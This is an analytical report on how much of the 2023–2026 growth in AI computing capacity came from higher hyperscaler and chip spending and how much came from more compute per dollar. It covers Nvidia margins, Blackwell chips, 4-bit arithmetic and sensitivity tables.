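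The companies' own disclosures are consistent with FactSet's figures. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to data centers. Microsoft spent $41 billion in the second quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, according to the technology news site btw.media.

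Epoch AI gets a slightly lower number from Microsoft's balance sheet. Microsoft's physical assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, with IT equipment contributing 57% of the growth and buildings 39%. Those figures are net of retired equipment, which was probably mostly servers and networking gear, so IT equipment's share of new spending was probably higher than 57%.

Together, these estimates give a very rough breakdown of the $416 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2025. About $137 billion bought AI chips, and about $50 billion bought other processors and server parts. The remaining $230 billion or so paid for buildings, power and cooling equipment, networking and assets unrelated to AI. Amazon has the most obvious of these unrelated assets. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the company's $220 billion budget for 2026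 also covers robots and satellites. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon's cloud unit accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the company's capex.

Capex can also rise well before the chip purchases it makes possible, because a company has to start paying for land and construction before it can install any chips.

### Buyers outside the five hyperscalers

Capex by the five hyperscalers also leaves out other buyers of AI chips. Those buyers owned the other 29% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, and they seem to have become more important since then.

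In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other customers, a group that includes specialized AI cloud companies and industrial firms. Sales to these other customers rose 195% from a year earlier. Since total data center revenue rose 110%, sales to hyperscalers must have grown about 71%. The other customers' share of data center revenue therefore rose from 31% to 44% in a year.

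Hyperscalers don't necessarily own a shrinking share of the world's compute now. Nvidia's figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, and Google's purchases of TPUs have also been growing fast. Nvidia may also define hyperscalers differently. But hyperscaler capex is now a worse guide to total spending on Nvidia's chips than it was in 2025, and probably understates the growth.

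Hyperscalers use some of the chips that other companies buy. Microsoft, for instance, rents capacity from outside providers, whose chip purchases count toward chip spending but may never appear in Microsoft's capex. Hyperscalers also lease whole data centers that other investors build. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets.

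### How companies are paying for it

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of their capex out of operating cash flow. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the five companies' cash capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends held, operating cash flow would no longer cover capex from around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moves that date to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter.

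In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. They spent $556.9 billion on capex and brought in $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). A year earlier, their operating cash flow exceeded capex by $143.5 billion.

The quarterly figures also support Epoch's date. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined deficit of about $26 billion in the third quarter, and Oracle was already spending more than it brought in. The five companies' deficit for the first nine months was only $14 billion, so they must still have had a surplus in the first half of the year.

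Epoch was less accurate about individual companies. It expected free cash flow to turn negative around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet and around the third at Meta. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, as Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reported. Meta's turned negative one quarter later. Both might become positive again for a while, since cash flow varies from quarter to quarter. Alphabet's third-quarter deficit of $9.1 billion included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and spending on an inventory of TPUs to sell. Without those two expenses, its cash flow might have been close to zero.

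Amazon's shortfall is harder to dismiss. Amazon (2026) reported that in the 12 months to September 2026 its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion. Those figures imply capex of about $211 billion, up 82%. Microsoft is the only one of the five whose operating cash flow still clearly covers its capex, and on Epoch's trend its capex would overtake its operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2028.

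The companies have filled the gap by borrowing more, selling shares and returning less money to shareholders. FactSet finds that new debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. In late October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale in June, though $40 billion of it was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. The five companies also cut their share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, to $13.6 billion.

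This doesn't mean they are running out of money. All five were profitable when Epoch published its analysis, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server or building over its useful life. Four of them have little debt relative to their earnings. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. Oracle is in the weakest position, and in July the rating agency S&P lowered its credit rating to one notch above speculative grade.

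Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, further growth depends more on lenders and investors. If capex kept growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, capex would be about 38% higher than cash flow a year after overtaking it and 91% higher after two years. Investors are already reacting to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported third-quarter results, although weak advertising sales also contributed.

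Forecasters expect spending to keep rising in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion in total, about 37% more than their 2026 guidance. Vanguard shows an analyst consensus of about $1.1 trillion for hyperscalers in 2027, up about 40%, with capex then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates during the boom, so spending may well level off later than they expect. But if capex stopped growing and chips kept the same share of it, hyperscalers could add more compute each year than the year before only by getting more compute per dollar.

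## How fast has compute per dollar improved?

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more compute each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, compute per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the annual improvement is 45%. Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers shifted their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

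The estimate covers 24 chips from six designers over 12 quarters. Epoch measures speed in total processing performance. The average for each quarter is still compute sold divided by dollars spent, but another way to write it is

compute per dollar = sum of (chip's share of spending × chip's compute per dollar)

In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent 53% of their money on the GB300 and 26% on the GB200, the rack versions of Nvidia's B300 and B200. Per dollar, the GB300 provides 2.33 times as much compute as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB200 provides 1.76 times as much. Together they contribute 0.53 × 2.33 + 0.26 × 1.76, or about 1.7, to the average. The other 21% of spending adds about 0.6, which brings the average to 2.3.

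### A flat start, then a spurt

The table shows the average for each quarter, calculated from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip figures. An H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1.

| Quarter | Compute per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
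| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Compute per dollar grew about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Growth had nearly stopped again by the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips already accounted for most spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49% a year, but its underlying data end in 2025.

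Because growth was so uneven, the yearly rate depends on how you calculate it. Epoch fits an exponential trend to all 12 quarters. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives 40% a year. Comparing calendar years gives an average of 53%, since chips bought in 2024 provided 23% more compute per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more than those bought in 2024. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because the 12 quarters include only one big change of chip generation.

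### Where the gains came from

Almost none of the gain came from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI assumes that the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 and keeps every other chip at one nominal price. If buyers in late 2025 had split their spending among chips as they did in mid-2024, compute per dollar would have risen by only about 10% instead of more than doubling. The fixed prices somewhat understate the effect of price cuts, because they leave out any discounts on older chips.

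Compute per dollar was flat in that period because the H100 gave buyers only 27% more compute per dollar than the A100, the chip before it. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but in 2023 it cost 2.5 times as much. The GB200, by contrast, is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and costs only about a quarter more than the H100 did in 2023.

Export rules also affected average compute per dollar. Nvidia's H20 for China provides only about a third as much compute per dollar as an H100. In mid-2024 it accounted for about 10% of spending and lowered the average by around 7%. The collapse of H20 sales in 2025 then raised the average without any improvement in the chips.

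Over a longer period, each new generation of chips has cost more, but performance has risen by a larger factor than price. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much compute per dollar. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. By this comparison of top chips, the recent trend is about as fast as the previous decade's, and the faster improvement in 2025 partly made up for the weak improvement from the A100 to the H100.

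### Nvidia's margin

Compute per dollar depends on Nvidia's prices as well as its chips' performance. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which implies a gross margin of around 80% on the chip. The silicon that does the calculations makes up less than 15% of the production cost. Memory is the largest item at $2,900, which Epoch AI calculates from 192 gigabytes at around $15 each.

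With margins this high, a chip's price can change by a very different percentage than its production cost. If memory prices doubled, a B200 would cost 45% more to make, but Nvidia could pass on the whole increase by raising the chip's price about 8%.

The margin on the H100 was even higher, at more than 85% according to the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. The investment firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 costs $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000, the technology news site TechRadar reported. By those estimates, an H100 sold for about nine times its production cost at a price of $30,000, and a B200 sells for about six times its production cost at $37,000.

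Much of the improvement from the H100 to the B200 seems to have come from a lower markup. In nominal dollars, a B200 provides about twice as much compute per dollar as an H100 did in 2023. Compute per dollar of production cost rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the smaller markup multiplied that by nearly 1.5, so the two contributed about equally. This split is rough, because the production costs are outside estimates and leave out research and development. But if Nvidia had sold the H100 at six times its production cost, or about $20,000, compute per dollar would have jumped in 2023 and risen much less in 2025.

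Shrinking markups can't keep improving compute per dollar at that pace indefinitely, and markups can rise again. They still have plenty of room to move in either direction. Epoch AI estimates that the components of four large designers' chips cost roughly $53 billion in 2025, less than a third of what buyers paid for AI chips that year.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

The chips with the most compute per dollar come from Google and Amazon. Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.5 times the average for late 2025. Amazon's Trainium2 provides nearly twice the average. The average is lower because most of the money goes to Nvidia.

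However, these figures make the custom chips look like better value than they are, because Nvidia's prices include the designer's profit margin and theirs don't. Google and Amazon earn that profit later, by renting out the chips or using them in products, and Epoch AI doesn't count it.

The TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for about 7% of spending in 2025 but supplied about 18% of the compute. If they had cost as much per unit of compute as a GB200, average compute per dollar that year would have been about 12% lower.

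The effect of custom chips on growth in compute per dollar is harder to judge, because Google was already buying its own cheap chips in early 2023. Among the Nvidia chips that Epoch lists separately, compute per dollar rose 2.8-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips. So custom chips don't explain the improvement, although they make compute look cheaper throughout the period. That could change because Google and Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to outside customers, at prices that don't appear in the data yet.

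### How much comes from lower-precision number formats?

AI chips have gotten faster partly because the number formats they typically use have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. According to Epoch AI, most of the easy gains from this were gone by 2025, and there is little or no room to shrink further.

Measuring compute as total processing performance cancels out most of this effect, because an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. The difference is large over long periods. The H100 does 17 times as many operations per dollar as the P100, but its operations use 8 bits and the P100's use at least 16. Weighted by bit width, the improvement is only about ninefold.

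Total processing performance doesn't cancel the effect completely, though, because it uses whichever format gives a chip its highest score, which for the GB300 is 4-bit. In Epoch AI's January sales data, the B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but costs 16% more, so it should provide 14% less compute per dollar. In the price-performance series, however, the GB300 provides 32% more than the GB200. The only plausible source of the difference is 4-bit arithmetic, which must be about 1.5 times as fast on the GB300 as on the GB200.

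The table shows how much the comparison with the H100 depends on this choice. It gives compute per dollar, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. The last row counts every operation equally, whatever its bit width, and assumes the GB200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

| What counts as compute | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Total processing performance | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
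| Operations in the fastest format | 1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Which row is right depends on the work. A company that runs its models at 4 bits gets several times as much compute per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, which has no 4-bit mode. A company that needs 8 bits gets 1.5 times as much, and would have done better to buy GB200s if it cared only about arithmetic.

If the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed and every other chip is left as it is, the trend falls from 49% to about 40% a year. The gain in 2025 falls from 91% to 67%, and the average doesn't rise in the last quarter. This version better matches totals in H100-equivalents, which also use 8-bit speed.

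The same pattern appears at other companies. The next table pairs older and newer chips from three designers, using prices and 8-bit speeds from Epoch AI's January data. The MI300X and MI355X are AMD's.

| Chip | Price | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | 8-bit compute per dollar (H100 at $26,000 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | 2.7 |
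| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | 2.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | 5.2 |

In each pair, the newer chip provides 12–14% less 8-bit compute per dollar than the older one. The prices are rough, especially AMD's. You et al. estimate that the MI300X costs between $10,000 and $15,000. A difference of this size could be an error for any one designer, but it's striking that all three show a decline. Companies presumably buy the newer chips for something besides 8-bit arithmetic, most likely memory.

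### Rated speed and useful work

When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Large models run across many chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

Rated arithmetic speed doesn't reflect improvements in a chip's memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 43% faster, according to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Epoch AI treats the two as one product with one price, so buyers who switched to the H200 got a better chip, but measured compute per dollar didn't rise.

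To capture such differences, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance, meaning how well chips run a finished model rather than train one, can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests.

Li used this index to calculate the 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run AI agents in the year to mid-2026. Installed 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. The chips already installed did not improve, so the whole gain came from the new ones. If the stock started at 1 unit of both compute and agent capacity, the new chips added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity. Per unit of rated compute, they were therefore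 about 2.2 times as good for running agents as the chips already installed.

Larger memories and faster links, including those that join 72 Blackwell chips in a rack, probably explain more of this than memory speed does. A B200 reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, but its arithmetic speed has increased by at least as much.

The dollar's buying power for running agents has therefore grown faster than 49% a year, perhaps much faster. But a single index can't represent every workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that agents need very different amounts of memory for each unit of computation, depending on the task and the model. The same chips would rank differently for an agent that operates a computer than for a simple chatbot. Training usually depends more on arithmetic than inference does, so the gain for training is likely smaller.

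SemiAnalysis reports that the cost of producing a token, the small chunk of text that models read and write, has fallen sharply because throughput per chip has risen much more than chip prices. Better software can also raise throughput, even on chips a company already owns, so this is weaker evidence of better hardware than it seems.

Measuring achieved speed for the whole market would take a lot of work. SemiAnalysis runs its benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips and spent over $3 million on a new dataset of realistic agent traffic. The older tests gave each chip a single prompt of fixed length, while agents work over many turns, reuse earlier text and call other programs. Achieved speed therefore also depends on which tasks the tester picks.

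### Servers, buildings and electricity

Chips also need servers, networking and power. If these other costs fall more slowly than the cost of chips, overall compute per dollar improves less than compute per dollar spent on chips.

Electricity makes little difference to the comparison between Nvidia's generations. Over four years at full power, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $1,700 of electricity (7% of its purchase price) and a B200 about $2,900 (8%). Including electricity lowers the B200's advantage in compute per dollar by only about 1%. It matters more for Google's cheap chips. A TPU v6e would use about $930 of electricity, 23% of its price, which would reduce its advantage over the H100 from 5.9-fold to 5.1-fold.

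Buildings, cooling and power equipment matter more. Their cost depends mostly on how many watts the chips draw, so the relevant measure is compute per watt. A B200 does about 1.8 times as much 8-bit work as an H100 per dollar of purchase price, but only 1.5 times as much per watt. If an H100's share of these costs equaled its purchase price, and the costs rose in proportion to power, the B200 would do about 1.6 times as much work per dollar overall.

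Epoch AI finds that over longer periods, the watts drawn per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, because energy efficiency has improved about as fast as compute per dollar. It gives the rate of efficiency improvement as around 40% a year, but also as a doubling every 2.7 years, which would be 29%. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year. So leaving out the costs of buildings and power probably makes Blackwell's gain in compute per dollar look a little too large and probably doesn't change the long-run trend much.

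A data center may cost far more than its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site Amazon built for Anthropic had a capital cost of $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The roughly one million Trainium2 chips there would cost only about $4 billion at $4,000 each. Epoch may have assumed a higher chip price in its site estimate, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but it's a good reason not to assume that compute is as cheap as the chips.

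### Older trends and price indexes

Before the current boom, most estimates had GPU price-performance growing by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. Epoch says Blackwell continues that trend and counts lower-precision arithmetic as an additional gain.

The recent 49% is higher, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is above 32%, but the two rates could easily reflect the same underlying hardware progress. The long-run figure compares chip generations, while the recent one tracks what buyers bought, which can change faster when a popular new chip replaces an old one. The recent series also starts when H100s were scarce and expensive and ends when Blackwell had almost replaced older chips. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the recent trend to about 40%, much closer to the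 old range.

Memory used to improve much more slowly than arithmetic. An older Epoch report, copied on the Longterm Wiki, found that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and speed doubled about every four. But the B200 improved on the H100 by similar factors in all three. A measure based on rated speed would have overstated earlier progress for work limited by memory, and it now seems to understate progress.

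When a product's quality changes, economists normally use a quality-adjusted price index, which estimates how the price would have changed if quality had stayed the same. There doesn't appear to be an official or academic index of this kind for AI chips. The closest recent work, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), covers the price of using AI models, which run on those chips. Prices fell about 10% a year when measured by tracking each model's posted price, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% when adjusted for the quality of the models on sale.

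The first method would fail for AI chips in the same way. Applied to Epoch's prices, it would count the H100's decline from $30,000 to $26,000 but nothing from the switch to Blackwell. The problem with adjusting for quality is deciding what counts as quality. When Zhu excluded results from tests that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price decline changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the main estimate. A quality-adjusted index for chips would be similarly sensitive to the weight it gave to memory, links between chips and 4-bit arithmetic.

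## What share of the growth came from each?

About 65% of the growth in AI compute added per year between 2023 and 2025 came from higher spending, and the other 35% came from more compute per dollar. Spending's share of the growth fell from 85% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, when Blackwell chips became dominant in the market.

These shares come from the quarterly spending and compute per dollar that Epoch AI lists for each type of chip. Multiplying the two and adding up the quarters gives the totals below. Spending is in late-2025 dollars. Compute per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and compute added is the number of H100s with the same total processing performance.

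| Year | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $38.9 billion | 0.88 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | $120.3 billion | 1.09 | 5.0 million |
| 2025 | $196.0 billion | 2.08 | 15.7 million |

From 2023 to 2024, spending grew by a factor of 3.10 and compute per dollar by 1.23, so compute added grew 3.81-fold. The natural logarithms of the two factors are about 1.13 and 0.21. Spending's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the two, or 85%. The next table shows the same calculation for each period.

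| Period | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute added | Spending's share | Compute per dollar's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 (Nvidia only) | 3.3× | 1.2× | 4.1× | 85% | 15% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× | 85% | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× | 43% | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0× | 2.4× | 11.9× | 65% | 35% |

If the rest of the market grew as Nvidia did from 2022 to 2023, about 73% of the growth in AI compute from 2022 to 2025 came from spending.

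The split changed more abruptly than calendar-year figures show. From the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, spending accounted for 95% of the growth. Over the next four quarters its share was 37%, because compute per dollar more than doubled while spending rose 57%. In the last quarter of 2025, spending's share rose to 87%. Spending has grown in every quarter, while most of the gain in compute per dollar came in a single year. So the split for any short period mostly depends on whether buyers were switching to a new generation of chips.

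### The step from 2022 to 2023

Only Nvidia's data cover nearly all of 2022, starting at the end of January. The costs in Epoch AI's January sales data add up to $9.7 billion for Nvidia's chips in 2022 and $29.2 billion in 2023. The compute added each year rose from about 269,000 H100-equivalents to 1.1 million. Those totals would put spending's share of the growth at 78%.

But that estimate is too low, because the cost column uses a fixed H100 price. With the yearly average prices in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the total for 2022 barely changes, since H100s made up a small part of sales that year, and the total for 2023 rises to $34.2 billion. On these figures, spending grew 3.5-fold, close to the 3.4-fold growth in the compute revenue that Nvidia reported for its nearest fiscal years. Spending's share of the growth rises to 88%, or about 85% after adjusting for 4% inflation. Filling in the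 missing month lowers the share by about one percentage point.

### Does the result depend on the method?

It does, by several points in either direction. The table shows spending's share under five methods. The first is the one used above.

| Method | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full years, constant dollars, total processing performance | 85% | 43% | 65% |
| Same, but comparing fourth quarters only | 71% | 43% | 59% |
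| Same, but in nominal dollars | 87% | 45% | 68% |
| Same, but counting 8-bit speed | 83% | 49% | 69% |
| Same, but for Nvidia's chips only | 89% | 39% | 63% |

The split depends most on which dates are compared. Spending accounts for 75% of the growth between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, because that period includes the whole 2023 surge, when quarterly spending quadrupled and compute per dollar fell by 2%. Comparing fourth quarters leaves out the surge and lowers spending's share to 59%.

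Spending grew about 2.4-fold a year, based on a trend fitted to all 12 quarters so that the result doesn't depend on just two end points. If compute per dollar grew 49% a year, as Epoch estimates, spending accounted for 69% of the growth in compute. That share would be 74% at the low end of Epoch's confidence interval for growth in compute per dollar, and 64% at the high end.

Measured in 8-bit operations, growth in 2025 came almost equally from spending and cheaper compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that compute added grew 2.7-fold that year. Spending grew 1.63-fold, so compute per dollar grew 1.66-fold. This split differs from the main result because of the GB300's extra speed at 4 bits. The 8-bit split is more relevant to a company that can't use 4-bit arithmetic.

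The Nvidia-only row removes the distortion from adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei to the data in 2024. AMD's and Amazon's chips provide far more compute per dollar than Nvidia's, so adding them exaggerates that year's improvement in compute per dollar. When those three companies and Google are excluded, spending accounts for 89% of the growth in 2024. The two-year split changes little, because Nvidia's switch to Blackwell has a larger effect on the 2025 average when only Nvidia's chips are included.

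Under all of these choices, spending accounts for most of the growth in 2024, about half or less in 2025, and 59–75% over the whole period.

### What if the chip prices are wrong?

Epoch AI derives Nvidia's chip counts from reported revenue, so an error in an assumed price changes the estimates of compute added and compute per dollar by the same factor but does not affect spending. The next table shows this effect for Blackwell chips from 2024 to 2025, using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's price ranges.

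| Blackwell prices | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute added | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($33,000 for a B200, $38,000 for a B300) | 1.63× | 2.05× | 3.33× | 41% |
| Central ($37,000 and $43,000) | 1.63× | 1.91× | 3.12× | 43% |
| High ($42,000 and $49,000) | 1.63× | 1.78× | 2.91× | 46% |

The share changes very little, considering how wide the price ranges are. If Epoch had overestimated every price in both years by the same percentage, the share would not change at all, because the error would cancel out of the growth rates. Only errors that differ between years or between generations of chips affect the share.

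An error in the H100's price could matter more, because that chip supplied most of the compute in 2023 and more than half in 2024. If its price fell from $35,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2024, which are the extremes of Epoch's ranges, spending's share of growth in 2024 would be 75% instead of 85%. If the price instead rose from $27,000 to $32,000, the share would be 94%. A rise seems unlikely, because buyers faced a shortage in 2023 and the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia had recently cut prices to $20,000–23,000. So if the H100 price is wrong, the 85% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

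Combining the worst cases for both generations puts spending's two-year share between about 61% and 70%.

Epoch's model gives about 15% fewer Blackwell chips than Nvidia's chief executive reported. If the whole gap came from assuming prices that were too high, raising Blackwell's compute to match the reported count would lower spending's share in 2025 to about 40%. But some of the gap probably came from assigning too little revenue to Blackwell. In that case, spending on Blackwell was also higher, and the split would change less.

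A mistake about which chips a company bought can have the same effect as a mistake about prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that raised the estimated compute of Google's TPUs by 36% but their total cost by less than 3%. In the new model, Google switches sooner to advanced chips such as the TPU v6e, which provide more compute per dollar. But an error of that size in the estimate for the v6e would change the 2025 split by only about one percentage point, because the v6e supplied 13% of that year's compute.

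An error in the assumed price of Amazon's chips would change the estimate of spending but not of compute. Doubling the assumed price of a Trainium2 would raise spending's share of the growth in 2025 by only about one percentage point.

### Can the split be extended to 2026?

The shares for 2026 can only be estimated roughly, because there is no complete estimate of chip spending for that year. Compute is easier to estimate, because the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found extends into 2026. Google's TPU shipments grew at about the same rate. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times the January data's estimate for Google a year earlier.

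Nvidia's revenue gives a high estimate of spending's share. Its data center revenue grew 117% in the quarter Kelly (2026) covered in August in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, and 110% in the next quarter, the latest reported. If spending on all AI chips grew that fast, it accounts for 81–85% of a 2.5-fold increase in compute. But Nvidia's figures include networking equipment, whose sales may have grown faster than chip sales.

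Capex gives a lower estimate of spending's share. Goldman expected the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to rise from about $410 billion in 2025 to more than $700 billion in 2026. If chip spending grew at the same rate, it would account for about 58% of the growth in compute. This is probably too low, because Nvidia's sales to other customers have grown much faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

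The true share is probably between these two estimates, and so above the 43% of 2025, as you would expect in the gap between Blackwell and Rubin. If Rubin spreads as fast as Blackwell did, compute per dollar could again account for half or more of the growth for about a year.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI spending to grow about 70% that year and compute per dollar to improve at its historical rate of about 30%. At those rates, compute would grow by a factor of 2.2, and spending would account for 67% of the growth. Actual growth in compute was a little faster.

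### The installed stock

For installed compute, the two factors are cumulative spending and the average compute per dollar of all purchases so far. The table adds Nvidia's 2022 sales, converted to late-2025 dollars, to the totals for 2023 to 2025, under the assumption that owners have retired no hardware.

| End of year | Cumulative spending | Average compute per dollar | Installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
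| 2023 | $50 billion | 0.83 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | $170 billion | 1.01 | 6.6 million |
| 2025 | $366 billion | 1.58 | 22.3 million |

The last column again gives the number of H100s with the same total processing performance. Counting 8-bit speed instead would lower the 2025 total to about 20 million, which matches Epoch's estimate.

In 2024, cumulative spending grew 3.4-fold and installed compute grew 4.2-fold, so spending accounted for 86% of the growth in installed compute. In 2025, spending grew 2.2-fold and installed compute 3.4-fold, which put spending's share at 63%. Over both years, its share was about 75%, ten percentage points higher than its share of the growth in newly added compute.

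Spending's share is higher because older purchases lower the average compute per dollar. Chips bought in 2025 provided 2.08 units of compute per dollar, but buyers had already spent $170 billion on older chips that provided half as much, so the average rose only to 1.58. If buyers spent another $196 billion in 2026 on chips no better than those of late 2025, the average would still rise by 16%, because those chips would provide more compute per dollar than most of the existing stock.

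For the year to mid-2026, the split depends heavily on how compute is measured. If chip spending in the first half of 2026 was double that of a year earlier, which is roughly consistent with Nvidia's results, cumulative spending grew about 2.1-fold over the year. Li found that the stock's rated compute grew 2.6-fold and its capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. Spending then accounts for about 78% of the growth in rated compute but only about half of the growth in agent capacity, because better hardware raised agent capacity more than it raised rated compute.

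### How much came from redirecting budgets?

Hyperscalers could raise chip spending in two ways: by raising capex, or by giving chips a larger part of it. A longer version of the identity separates the two:

compute added = capex × share of capex spent on AI chips × compute per chip dollar

The calculation below covers only the five hyperscalers. It uses Vanguard's capex series, adjusted for inflation, and the earlier assumptions about the hyperscalers' share of chip spending. Under those assumptions, chips made up 14% of their capex in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The calculation also assumes that hyperscalers get the market's average compute per dollar. They probably get somewhat more, because Google and Amazon pay little for their own chips.

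| Period | Capex | Chips' share of capex | Compute per chip dollar | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 1.5× | 2.2× | 1.2× | 4.1× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.7× | 1.04× | 1.9× | 3.4× |
| 2023 to 2025 | 2.6× | 2.3× | 2.4× | 13.8× |

Because the three growth factors for 2023 to 2025 are similar, each accounts for about a third of the growth. Larger budgets account for 36%, redirected budgets for 32% and better compute per dollar for 33%.

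In 2024, redirecting budgets toward chips was the largest factor, accounting for 56% of the growth, while growth in capex accounted for 30%. In 2025, redirecting budgets accounted for only 3% and growth in capex for 43%. The shift toward chips was probably even more important in 2023 than in 2024. Hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023 while Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled, so almost none of these companies' growth in compute can have come from larger total budgets.

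The share of growth that came from redirected budgets is uncertain. The estimate is based on hyperscalers buying 60% of the chips in 2023, but the share would be 36% of the two-year growth if they bought 50%, and 27% if they bought 70%. Epoch found that capex including finance leases grew 72% a year, and using that rate would shift about three percentage points from redirected budgets to larger budgets.

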